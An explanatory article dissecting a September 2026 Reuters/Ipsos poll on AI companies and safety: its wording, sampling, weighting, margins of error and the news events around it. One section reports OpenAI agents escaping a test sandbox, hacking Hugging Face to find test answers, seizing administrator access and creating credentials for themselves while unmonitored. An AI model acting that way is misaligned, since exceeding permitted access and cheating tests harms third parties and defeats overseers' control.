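# The Reuters/Ipsos poll of September 2026 on AI companies and safety

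## What the poll asked and what it found

For the Reuters/Ipsos poll of September 2026 on AI companies and safety, Ipsos surveyed 1,277 US adults online over the four days ending 20 September. The questions covered, among other topics, AI companies' efforts to prevent serious harm, the choice between safe development and national leadership, and slowing AI down. Reuters published the results on 22 September. The subject was already in the news. A researcher at Anthropic had quit that month over fears for humanity's survival, and OpenAI had disclosed over the summer that its AI agents had escaped a test and hacked another company.

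Reuters is an international news agency that supplies articles to newspapers, broadcasters and websites around the world, some of which shorten or reword them. Ipsos, a market research company, does the polling. It began in France in 1975 and has traded on the Paris stock exchange since 1999, according to its 2026 survey report for Google. It works in 90 markets and employs nearly 20,000 people, according to its *Cost of living remains top of mind for voters* (2026).

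Reuters and Ipsos jointly poll Americans about twice a month. Ipsos' *Latest U.S. opinion polls* (2026), a running list on the company's website, includes a dozen Reuters/Ipsos polls between early May and mid-October, most of them about President Trump, the cost of living, the war in Iran and the November midterm elections. The polls occasionally cover AI. In June, 53% of respondents worried that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work, while 37% did not and 10% were unsure or gave no answer, according to Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026).

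The September questions on AI seem to have been a small part of a political survey. The only Reuters/Ipsos poll that Ipsos lists for 17–20 September has a headline about Republicans, Trump and the cost of living, and the entry doesn't mention AI. *Trump approval falls to record low of 32% as high costs bite* (Lange, 2026) drew on a four-day Reuters/Ipsos poll that closed on the same Sunday. This was almost certainly one questionnaire, so people with strong feelings about AI are unlikely to have taken part for that reason. However, respondents may have answered the AI questions right after questions about the president.

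### The results

The table lists every AI result in *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026), the Reuters article of 22 September. The last column is 100 minus the published figures. Ipsos rounds to whole percentages, so values in that column can be off by a point.

| Subject | Larger or only reported answer | Other side | Remainder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI companies' efforts to prevent serious harm to society | 73% worry that companies haven't gone far enough | No figure | 27%, with no breakdown |
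| What is more important for the US | 73%: ensuring that AI is developed safely and responsibly | 23%: staying ahead of the rest of the world | 4% |
| Slowing down AI development | 55%: a good thing | 13%: a bad thing | 32% not sure or no answer |
| AI's impact on society | 39%: negative | 11%: positive | 50% not sure or no answer |
| News that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown, more oversight and safety standards | 69% had followed it | No figure | 31%, with no breakdown |
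| Federal officials' part in setting safety standards | "Most" want a major role for them; no figure | No figure | No figure |
| AI companies' ability to regulate themselves | "Many" lack confidence in it; no figure | No figure | No figure |

The poll's margin of error is plus or minus 3 percentage points. Earlier results are available only for the question on AI's impact, which Reuters and Ipsos first asked in March 2026. The 39% who called the impact negative were the largest share so far, up from 36% in August.

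The last two rows are much weaker evidence than the rest. "Most" should mean more than half, but it could be 51% or 85%, and "many" could be a minority. The poll may not have asked a separate question about self-regulation. Lange reports both findings in one sentence, and the lack of confidence may be an interpretation of the answers about federal officials.

The number 73 appears twice in the table, which is a coincidence and an easy one to trip over. One 73% is a judgment on companies: these respondents worry that the firms have done too little. The other 73% is a preference about national priorities, and someone could hold it while thinking the companies are doing a fine job. Equally, a person might distrust the companies and still want the United States to stay ahead of China. The two groups must overlap, since 73 and 73 add up to 146, but the arithmetic guarantees only that 46% of respondents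 gave both answers. The true share lies somewhere between 46% and 73%, and the article doesn't give it. (The same number turns up in two other places nearby. Trump's approval among Republicans stood at 73% in that week's poll, as Lange reported, and ten days later another pollster found 73% of Americans concerned about a possible AI threat to human survival.)

The Reuters headline rounds 73% up to "three out of four". The two-point difference is about 25 of the 1,277 respondents and is smaller than the margin of error, so the rounding matters little. International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026) uses "nearly three-quarters", which is closer.

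### What "AI companies" and "safety" mean here

In this debate, AI companies are the firms that build large general-purpose AI models, which power chatbots and the "agents" that carry out tasks such as writing and running computer code with little supervision. Lange names OpenAI, which launched ChatGPT in 2022, and Anthropic. Google is another. Nothing in the article indicates that Ipsos gave respondents a list or a definition, so people answered about whichever firms came to mind, which for someone living beside a noisy new data center could have been the company that owns it.

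AI safety is the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. For a company, this includes testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, watching how customers use it, guarding it against theft and sometimes holding it back. People might use AI to cause harm, such as by breaking into computer networks or defrauding someone. An AI system might also cause harm itself by acting in ways its makers did not intend and cannot easily stop. The fear that AI could wipe out humanity is mostly about this second kind of harm.

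Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, treated the two dangers separately. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, concluded from the answers that Americans have significant concerns about future AI threatening humans but worry much more about people using AI to harm others. The Reuters article doesn't make this distinction. It refers to "serious harm to society", which ordinary readers could take to include job losses, though specialists often treat those separately from safety. The 73% could therefore include both people afraid of being laid off and people afraid of extinction.

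"Safely and responsibly", in the question about national priorities, is at least as broad. It doesn't specify any rule or test that a company would have to meet, or anything the country would have to give up. The slowdown question is more definite. A slowdown means developing AI at a lower pace, which is different from a pause (a temporary stop) or a ban. That 55% of respondents favored slowing down does not by itself show that they support a pause or a ban.

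### How much is known of the wording

The poll's wording is known only through the Reuters article, which paraphrases it, and the published versions differ. In Lange's first sentence, 73% of Americans "worry" that companies haven't gone far enough to prevent "serious harm". In the headline, they "say" that firms are not doing enough to prevent "disaster". In Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026), a shorter version on the Bangladeshi news site bdnews24, they "believe" it. People can worry that companies haven't done enough without believing it. "Worry" is the safest of the three verbs because it comes from the body of the original article, but it is still a reporter's word and perhaps not the questionnaire's.

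Pollsters usually publish a topline, a document that gives each question's exact wording, its answer options and the percentages. Ipsos (2026) published one for the Reuters/Ipsos poll of 21–24 August. One question was whether the country is heading in the right direction or is off on the wrong track. Of the respondents, 16% chose right direction, 69% chose wrong track, 14% chose "Don't know" and 1% skipped the question. The topline also gives these percentages for registered voters, Republicans, Democrats and independents.

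A topline also shows how strongly people feel. In August, 33% of adults approved of Trump's performance and 65% disapproved. Only 13% of adults approved strongly, while 49% disapproved strongly. No such breakdown is available for the 73% who worry about AI companies. If Ipsos offered degrees of worry, most of that group may be very worried or only mildly worried. The article also doesn't split any of the AI answers by party, age or sex.

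It also doesn't give the order of the questions, which could matter for the slowdown result in particular. Respondents who had just read that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown might be more willing to call one a good thing.

### Forced choices and middle options

Where the question format is missing, it can be partly guessed from the percentage left over after adding the two sides. A forced-choice question offers two sides and no middle option, such as "neither", "equal" or "not sure", that would let a respondent avoid taking a side. A few people skip even forced-choice questions, so the two sides rarely add up to exactly 100%.

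The question about safe development and staying ahead looks like a forced choice, since its two sides add up to 96%. In the August topline from Ipsos, between 1% and 3% of adults skipped any given question, while between 5% and 16% chose "Don't know" where Ipsos offered it. The remaining 4% is nearer to what skipping alone would produce, but too close to settle the matter. The remainders of 32% on the slowdown question and 50% on AI's impact are far too large for skipping alone, so Ipsos must have offered some way of not taking a side on those questions.

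The answers the poll offered on AI's impact are less clear. The article describes that entire half of the sample as unsure or not answering, but some pollsters offer separate answers for being unsure and for seeing good and bad equally. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked in February about AI's impact on society over the next 20 years, 31% chose "Equally positive and negative" and only 13% chose "Not sure". Half the sample is high compared with that 13%, so Reuters's description may also cover people who chose a "neither" or "equal" answer.

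A "no answer" figure can describe different people depending on whether the pollster offered "not sure" as an option. In the topline of a June survey, Pew Research Center (2026) explains that when it offers "not sure", "no answer" contains only people who skipped the question online or refused it by telephone. When it doesn't offer that option, "no answer" also includes telephone respondents who say they don't know.

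Reuters and Ipsos have removed a middle option from one of their own questions, on Trump's job performance. In August 2025, when respondents could answer "not sure", 40% approved and 54% disapproved. In the next poll that Lange reported, which did not offer that option, 42% approved and 56% disapproved. Both figures rose two points, so the gap stayed at 14. These were separate samples taken weeks apart, so changes this small could be chance, but they are what we would expect when a few undecided people have to choose.

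Ranking the September results by their headline numbers is risky. Support was 73% for safe development and 55% for a slowdown, but among respondents who took a side, 76% chose safety over staying ahead and 81% called a slowdown good. The slowdown question has the smaller majority largely because so many people did not take a side. How they would have answered if pressed is unknown, and there is no good reason to assume that they would have split four to one like the rest.

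## Who was interviewed and how exact the figures are

The 1,277 respondents represented more than 250 million adults, or about 200,000 each. Random selection makes this workable because, if every adult has a known chance of being chosen, a statistician can calculate how far the sample is likely to differ from the population. The size of the population hardly matters, so a random sample of 1,277 describes the United States about as well as it would describe Ohio. The poll's accuracy depends much more on how Ipsos found the respondents and who chose to answer.

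### How Ipsos recruits its respondents

Lange reports only that the September poll took place online. Ipsos almost certainly drew the sample from its KnowledgePanel, because it used that panel for polls shortly before and after. The KnowledgePanel is a probability-based panel, a standing group of survey members recruited by random selection, so almost anyone in the population could have been chosen. Ipsos (2026) used it for the Reuters/Ipsos poll of 15–18 May, the monthly polls in June and July, and two polls in late August. The ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) poll of 9–13 October also used it.

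Ipsos starts recruiting by mail, according to a description it wrote for the Pew Charitable Trusts, a nonprofit that sponsored one of its surveys in October 2025 (Ipsos, 2026). It sorts the home addresses on the US Postal Service's delivery list into groups, then draws a random sample that matches the country's geography and demographics. (Until 2009 it recruited by dialing random telephone numbers, but more and more households had only cellphones.) Each selected household gets a letter, a reminder postcard and a second letter. If nobody replies and Ipsos can match a phone number to the address, it calls. A household without internet gets a web-enabled device and free internet service.

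New panel members fill in a profile survey that tells Ipsos their age, education and income. For each poll, Ipsos randomly selects some members, giving a higher chance to people from groups underrepresented on the panel, and emails them a link. Members typically get no more than one survey a week, and Ipsos uses raffles and sweepstakes to encourage them to keep taking part. Ipsos invited 7,730 members to the October 2025 survey, and 5,357 (69%) completed it.

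That survey was open for eight days and the September poll for four. Ipsos typically sends its first reminder after three days, so unless it sent reminders sooner in September, the poll probably slightly overrepresented people who open survey invitations promptly. It is not known whether those people think differently about AI.

The last step is weighting, which means counting some answers more than others so that the sample matches the population. Suppose college graduates make up 35% of adults but 45% of the people who answered. Each graduate then counts as 35/45, or 0.78, of a person, and everyone else counts as 65/55, or 1.18. Pollsters have to match many traits at once, so they adjust for one trait after another and repeat the process until all the totals fit, a method called raking. For the poll of 28–31 August, Ipsos weighted by gender, age, race, education, region, metropolitan residence,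 household income, party identification and 2024 vote.

Views on AI differ somewhat by party. In June, 61% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans worried about AI taking a job in their household, Reuters reported. With that 14-point gap, a sample with 5 percentage points too many Democrats and 5 too few Republicans would put the national figure off by 0.7 points. Weighting can correct this, but not an error that arises because people who answer surveys differ from those who don't in something Ipsos has no national figure for, such as how they feel about technology.

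### Panels that anyone can join

Many polls instead use an opt-in panel, whose members signed themselves up. Weighting can give such a panel the right mix of ages and regions, but nobody knows how likely any particular adult was to be in it, and the results can be badly wrong. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, an article for the research website Our World in Data, Roser (2026) cites an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew Research Center asked its own randomly recruited panel the same question, the figure was 3%.

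Part of the explanation is probably that some people click through surveys for the reward. If one respondent in ten agrees with whatever is on the screen, a belief that 3% of people hold will show up at nearly 13%, while one that 73% hold will show up at 76%. Careless agreement inflates the figures for rare opinions most, so an alarming finding about a small minority in an opt-in poll deserves more suspicion than one about a large majority.

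Some polls about AI use samples of this kind. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank, surveyed 1,007 likely voters over two days in June for its *AI Toplines* (2026). It found respondents through web panels, which are usually opt-in, and weighted them partly by whether they passed attention checks. The institute gives a margin of error of 4.2 points. For an opt-in sample, such a margin is valid only if self-selected people, once weighted, answer like randomly selected ones, and the Holocaust poll is a good reason to doubt that.

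### Working out the margin of error

The margin of error is the range around a percentage within which chance in choosing the sample would usually keep it, by convention 95 times in 100. The formula is:

margin = 1.96 × √(deff × p(1 − p) / n)

Here n is the number of respondents, and p is the share who gave a particular answer. The design effect, deff, is the factor by which weighting and sample design increase a result's variance compared with a simple random sample. The formula uses 1.96 because 95% of the area under a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its center.

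With no design effect (deff = 1), a sample of 1,277 respondents has a margin of error of 2.7 points when p is 50%. When p is 73%, p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 to about 0.197 and the margin falls to 2.4 points. Pollsters usually quote the margin for 50% because it is the largest.

Lange's margin of error of 3 points is rounded. For the June poll of 4,531 adults, Ipsos (2026) gave a margin of 1.5 points, and Reuters printed 2. The September margin was probably 2.8 points, the figure Ipsos reported in May for 1,271 respondents.

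The design effect can be calculated from the reported margin of error. In the poll of 21–24 August, Ipsos interviewed 1,215 people and reported a margin of 2.9 points. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of 2.81. The square of 2.9/2.81 is about 1.06, although 2.9 is rounded, so anything from 1.03 to 1.10 would fit. Ipsos published a design effect of 1.05 for the poll a week later. The surplus of graduates in the example above would alone produce a design effect of 1.04, so the weights in these polls must vary fairly little.

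The table applies a design effect of 1.05 to the September results.

| Answer | Share | Margin of error, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worry that AI companies haven't gone far enough to prevent serious harm | 73% | 2.5 |
| Safe and responsible development is more important | 73% | 2.5 |
| Had followed the news of companies calling for a slowdown | 69% | 2.6 |
| Slowing down AI would be good | 55% | 2.8 |
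| AI's impact on society is negative | 39% | 2.7 |
| Staying ahead of the world is more important | 23% | 2.4 |
| Slowing down AI would be bad | 13% | 1.9 |
| AI's impact on society is positive | 11% | 1.8 |

Sampling error is very unlikely to explain any of the main findings. The poll found that 55% favor a slowdown, and the true share of adults could be anywhere from 52% to 58%, a majority either way. The margin of error is wider for the lead of one answer over another, because each person who switches sides changes the lead by two. Even so, the 42-point lead of "good" over "bad" on the slowdown question is far larger than its margin of about 4 points.

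Other pollsters lose more precision to weighting. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, gives a design effect of 1.68 for a survey of 1,330 adults in February and March, and so a margin of error of 3.5 points. Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the size of the simple random sample that would be equally exact. That is about 790 people for the Annenberg survey and about 1,220 for the September Reuters/Ipsos poll. AP-NORC (2026), a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research organization at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults in late September and still had a margin of 2.9 points, which implies a design effect of about 1.9.

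Ipsos's figure is low partly because the company does much of its correcting before anyone answers, by inviting more people from groups that are underrepresented in its panel. Some pollsters deliberately recruit extra members of a small group to describe it better, which raises the figure because each of those extra people must count for less in national totals. Pew Research Center (2026) did this with Hispanic adults in 2019, Black adults in 2022 and Asian adults in 2023.

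The design effect reflects how even the weights are. A low one doesn't show that a poll is accurate, because a sample with perfectly even weights can still be unrepresentative.

### Was the rise from 36% to 39% real?

According to Lange, the 39% who called AI's impact on society negative were up from 36% "last month". Both numbers carry sampling error, so the margin for the change has to combine the two:

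margin = 1.96 × √(0.36 × 0.64 / n₁ + 0.39 × 0.61 / n₂)

The September sample size, n₂, is 1,277. The August sample size, n₁, is less certain because Reuters and Ipsos ran at least two polls that month and Lange doesn't say which one produced the 36%. The choice makes almost no difference to the margin, which is 3.80 points with the 1,215 respondents of 21–24 August and 3.84 with the 1,167 respondents of 28–31 August. A design effect of 1.05 in both months raises either figure to about 3.9.

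A 3-point rise could therefore be due to chance. If opinion had not changed, two polls of this size would still differ by 3 points or more about one time in eight. The best single estimate is still a 3-point rise, but the data are compatible with anything from a 1-point fall to a 7-point rise. Rounding adds more uncertainty, since the unrounded change could be anywhere from 2 to 4 points, and a change of nearly 4 would just about exceed the margin of error for the change.

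The shorter Reuters version's claim that "AI anxiety hits new high" is true of the poll readings but may or may not be true of the country. Reuters and Ipsos would have needed about 2,100 respondents in each month for a 3-point change to equal the margin of error on that change. A steady rise over several months would also be better evidence than a single increase.

### Why the party figures are rougher

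The margin of error is larger for each party than for the whole sample, because it varies with the inverse square root of the number of people interviewed, so a group a quarter of the size has twice the margin. For the poll of 21–24 August, Ipsos gave margins of 5.6 points for Republicans (324 people), 5.3 for Democrats (357) and 4.4 for independents and others (534). AP-NORC's larger September sample had margins about a point smaller for Republicans (4.7) and Democrats (4.3), but a larger one (6.6) for the 405 people in neither group.

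Comparisons between parties are less exact still. In the August poll, the margin of error for a difference between Republicans and Democrats was √(5.6² + 5.3²), or about 7.7 points, so a party gap of 5 or 6 points in a Reuters/Ipsos poll of the usual size could easily be chance. The June poll of 4,531 adults was much better for comparing parties. Its party margins were 2.6 and 2.7 points, which gives a margin of 3.7 points for a difference between them. The 14-point gap in worry about jobs is far larger than that.

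### Errors outside the margin

These calculations cover only sampling error, the chance difference between the people interviewed and the whole population. Polls are subject to several other kinds of error, some of which can be larger.

Careless answering is probably a small problem here, though pollsters check for it on randomly recruited panels too. *Polling on AI usage* (2026), an October survey of 2,015 adults on the KnowledgePanel by the research group Epoch AI, listed a made-up AI service among the real ones. Ipsos removes anyone who claims to use it before delivering the data.

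Some careless people will get through any such filter. If 5% of the September respondents had picked at random between safe development and staying ahead, a true majority of 74% would have come out as 73%, because random answers pull the result toward an even split.

Question wording can shift results by far more than the margin of error. Roser compared five random-sample surveys about AI. 9% of respondents chose the positive answer in Pew's and Gallup's surveys, but 34% did in Quinnipiac's, which asked whether AI would do more good or more harm. The 25-point difference is about nine times the September poll's margin of error. It comes from different questions asked in different months, and much of it comes from whether people could choose a middle answer. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys.

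The effect of question order is harder to judge. Pollsters can easily offset the effect of answer order within a question by varying it, as AP-NORC did when it showed half its sample the options in reverse in a question about the direction of the country. But this doesn't remove the influence of one question on the next. To measure that, Ipsos would have had to ask half its sample about a slowdown before mentioning that AI companies were calling for one. Lange reports no such experiment, so the 55% could be several points too high or not too high at all.

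Non-response may be the most serious of these errors. Its size is the share of people missing multiplied by how much they differ from those who answered. In the October 2025 survey, 31% of the invited panel members did not take part. If their views on a question had differed by 10 points from those of the people who did, even after weighting, the result would have been off by 3.1 points, which is more than the September margin. The 31% also leaves out the households that never answered Ipsos's letters, which are usually the large majority in American mail recruitment. If 90% of the public would never join the panel and their views differed by 5 points, the error would be 4.5 points.

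Nobody can observe that difference directly, because the people in question did not answer, and it could bias the poll either way. People who dislike computers may be less willing to join an online panel, in which case the poll understates worry about AI. But people who follow the news closely may be more willing to join, and they would have heard more that month about researchers quitting in alarm. Ipsos also conducted its poll of 28–31 August in English only. If it did the same in September, adults who speak only Spanish could not take part, and weighting the answers of English-speaking Hispanic adults only partly makes up for their absence.

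## The events in the news, and whether they changed opinion

When Ipsos began interviewing on 17 September, there had been two months of alarming news about AI. In July OpenAI admitted that its AI agents had broken into another company. In September a researcher quit Anthropic with a warning about human extinction, a colleague gave a numerical estimate of the risk, and within days the heads of the leading AI companies agreed that AI should advance more slowly. Some respondents were probably reacting to these events, but most of the worry seems to predate them.

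### The Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face runs a website where researchers and companies store and share AI models and data. On 16 July it announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agent was its own. OpenAI had been testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems, and had reduced their tendency to refuse for the test. Without any human directing them to attack a real company, the agents got out of the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

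The headlines were blunter. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026), from the German broadcaster DW, quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling the event "a significant security incident". Someone who saw only the headline would have had a roughly accurate idea of what happened.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, gives the fullest account of the damage. The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took complete control of one, and obtained credentials for the company's internal messaging and a limited amount of private data. They also copied some private test data into a public dataset. Inside OpenAI, they gained full administrator access to a group of research computers. OpenAI had already reported, in an update on 28 July, that its agents had used four accounts on four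 other online services during the incident, and a few more during other tests. It found no effect on its customers' data or its products. The damage was modest for a hack that made news around the world, and the hack made news because software had carried it out unprompted.

OpenAI was slow to recognize what its agents were doing. In late May one of its teams saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet, neither of which the tests allowed. On 5 July the security team opened an incident because agent activity had knocked out an internal service, but the people leading the response did not realize how much the agents had been communicating. They repaired the service, and the tests resumed. The agents got into Hugging Face on 11 July. An OpenAI security alert followed on 19 July, and the next day the company connected the activity with the break-in. In its July post OpenAI credited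 its own security team with discovering the activity internally. That is true, but the alert came three days after Hugging Face had announced the break-in.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It locked away the research model that had done most of the damage, temporarily stopped one kind of training for models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the models' behavior and published their own report. OpenAI also conceded that the monitoring it used elsewhere had not been running on these tests. It estimated that this monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

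Journalists concentrated on what OpenAI had missed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlighted OpenAI's finding that its training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behavior. It also described a separate test run in which another unreleased model had created an administrator credential for itself. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, wrote that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, was gentler. He thanked OpenAI for its help but said that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret". This view suits Hugging Face's business, which is built on open sharing.

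This incident was the news that summer most relevant to whether AI companies have gone far enough to prevent serious harm, because one of the largest had admitted that its safeguards failed and that it had overlooked the early signs.

### A resignation and an estimate

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was in the news by 9 September. *AISN #81* (2026), a newsletter from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, reports that Coxon warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (the study of how to make AI systems act as their developers intend), then supported the warning and put the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10%.

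The 10% figure is Hubinger's personal judgment. There is no record of past cases from which to calculate such a probability, and other specialists give much lower or higher numbers. According to the newsletter, Hubinger also judged current models to be low-risk, so the 10% refers to systems that companies might build in the coming years. Lange reported the 10% without mentioning his view of current models, and many respondents had probably heard only that figure.

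Two other warnings from the same autumn came too late to affect the poll. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports in *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), an appeal to the companies' staff. Reuters had published the poll more than two weeks before Bengio's appeal.

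### The companies call for a slowdown

Most of the calls that Ipsos asked about came on Saturday 12 September. That morning Anthropic's chief executive published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. Three rivals endorsed it within nine hours, according to a timeline in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Two senior people at Anthropic had raised a similar idea in June, writing that AI systems might soon be able to improve themselves without human help and that being able to slow development worldwide would "likely be a good thing", as the Greek news site To Vima reported.

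| When (2026, US Eastern time) | Who | What they called for or endorsed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June | Anthropic's heads of policy and of its research institute | The ability to slow AI development worldwide |
| 26 August | OpenAI | "Pacing capabilities when needed" to keep safeguards ahead of the risks |
| 12 September, 10 a.m. | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Slower improvement of AI models, with a plan for regulation |
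| About 11 a.m. | Elon Musk, SpaceX | "Dario is right" |
| 12:30 p.m. | Sam Altman, OpenAI | Agreement that "we need to pace the frontier" |
| 7 p.m. | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The direction of the essay, with details still to work out |

Only Amodei set out a plan that Saturday. Musk's statement was three words long, but Berkowitz considered it the shock of the day because Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. Altman had backed the position with more action, since OpenAI had already held back some of its training. He also told *Fortune* magazine that the company would not sell shares to the public this year because it had too much safety work to do.

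None of the four asked for a halt. Amodei wrote that progress "will still seem fast", and that American companies should slow by no more than their lead over China, because otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a forced pause and a ban on the most advanced AI. A respondent who had heard that "AI companies want a slowdown" could have pictured anything from Amodei's proposal to Sanders's.

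Some people doubted the companies' motives. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Sacks wrote that night that if they didn't, the appeal was just an election-season trick or a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that a company shapes to suit itself. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself. Karpf also pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it now wanted to slow, while preparing to sell its shares to the public. AP's *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), from later in September, raises similar suspicions about what the companies had to gain.

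The practical objection was that each company was free to slow down but would lose ground to the others if it did. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) listed competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and resistance from President Trump among the obstacles. The article came out on 16 September, the day before Ipsos began interviewing, so respondents who followed the story closely would have come across the doubts as well as the calls to slow down.

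This news could have moved opinion either way. A chief executive who says the technology is advancing too fast gives people a reason to worry. But people might also conclude that the companies were finally behaving responsibly, and so be less inclined to say they haven't gone far enough.

### The evidence that opinion moved

The main evidence that the events changed opinion comes from the monthly Reuters/Ipsos question about AI's impact on society. The share answering "negative" rose from 36% in August to a record 39% in September, but the rise could be chance.

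The timing of the polls also limits what the rise can show. Ipsos conducted its two late-August polls a month or more after OpenAI's disclosure, so any alarm the disclosure caused in July would already be in the 36%. The comparison with September therefore covers only what happened in between: the resignation, Hubinger's estimate, the companies' calls and possibly OpenAI's August report, which came out between the two August polls. Looking for an effect of the break-in itself would mean comparing June or early July with August, but Lange gives no figure for those months. Since September was a record, we know only that no earlier reading was higher. The earlier readings could have climbed steadily from March, or stayed flat and jumped in August.

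YouGov, which interviews people from its own opt-in panel, also surveyed Americans for *The Economist* on 18–21 September, overlapping with Ipsos on three days. Judging by the title of YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), concern was increasing fast. In the survey, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious". Two pollsters using different panels are unlikely to find a rise through the same accident, so a real increase is more believable. But the title doesn't show when the increase began, which matters more than its speed in judging whether the events changed opinion.

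YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned that AI could end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% more recently, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. The same events were in the news for both groups, which suggests that frightening news didn't move the whole country. People may take their cue from politicians they trust, and Trump favors fast development. The events could still have mattered, but mainly to people who were politically ready to be alarmed.

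### Worry before the summer

Americans were already worried about AI in Reuters/Ipsos polls long before these events. In May 2023, half a year after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, 61% believed that AI could threaten civilization and more than two-thirds were concerned about its negative effects, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) reported that in August 2025, 71% were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, and 67% expected unpredictable consequences that people would ultimately be unable to control. The latter fairly describes what happened at Hugging Face eleven months later.

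In June 2026, six weeks before OpenAI's disclosure, 53% of respondents said they feared for a job in their household. Reuters found that this worry was spread fairly evenly across ages, sexes and levels of education. News may have influenced these answers too, since the survey followed a wave of AI-related job cuts at large companies, but that news was not about rogue agents or extinction.

Other pollsters found much the same that spring. In May, 71% of Americans told YouGov that AI development was moving too fast, four months before the chief executives agreed with them. In the same poll, 51% were pessimistic about AI's effects on society and 25% were optimistic, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) describes a June survey by Pew Research Center in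 which about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI.

The polls asked different questions, so their percentages can't be read as a trend. The 71% in 2025 feared for the labor market, while the 53% in 2026 feared for their own household, which is a narrower concern, so the lower figure doesn't mean that worry about jobs fell. Similarly, 61% told Reuters and Ipsos in 2023 that AI could threaten civilization, but only 46% told YouGov that they were very or somewhat concerned about it ending the human race. The polls show that large majorities gave worried answers to several questions before the summer of 2026. If around 70% of the public was already worried, the events could have made only the other 30% newly worried.

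The events may instead have changed how much attention people paid. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters, finished in early June, in which 27% thought human extinction from AI likely but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. The title overstates this a little, since a person can care about something that isn't one of their top two concerns. But salience (how much an issue matters to people compared with others) could still rise a lot without anyone changing their mind about the danger. Berkowitz reported that by mid-September, members of Congress were begging the Speaker to keep the House in session to deal with AI. That suggests politicians had changed their minds about what voters cared about, which a poll question about worry would hardly pick up.

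### What a before-and-after comparison can show

Comparing a poll taken before an event with one taken after it measures change. To estimate the event's effect, we also have to subtract whatever change would have happened without it:

effect = (after − before) − change that would have happened anyway

Polls can measure opinion after the events, but nobody can observe what it would have been without them. Earlier trends give some idea. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported a Quinnipiac poll in which the share of Americans expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose 11 points to 55% between April 2025 and March 2026. On a similar question from Bentley University and Gallup, the "more harm than good" share rose from 31% to nearly 40% in a year, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. The share who feel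 angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026, according to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*.

Opinion can also soften. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI* reports that YouGov's figure fell from 46% in 2023 to 36% by December 2024. YouGov found it rising again in 2025.

| Question | Period | Change, in points | Points per month |
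| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | 2023 to December 2024 | −10 | about −0.5 |
| More harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | April 2025 to March 2026 | +11 | 1.0 |
| More harm than good (Bentley–Gallup) | One year, before September 2026 | about +8 | about 0.7 |
| Angry about AI (Rutgers) | Late 2024 to August 2026 | +11 | about 0.5 |
| Negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | August to September 2026 | +3 | 3 |

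If negative opinion was already growing by 1 point a month, as in the Quinnipiac figures, the events of September account for at most 2 of the 3 points in the Reuters/Ipsos series. The margin of error is about 4 points, so the effect could easily be zero, but it could also be 5 points, which would be a lot for three or four weeks. The trend is only a rough guide, because the questions differ and the decline up to 2024 shows that opinion doesn't keep moving in one direction.

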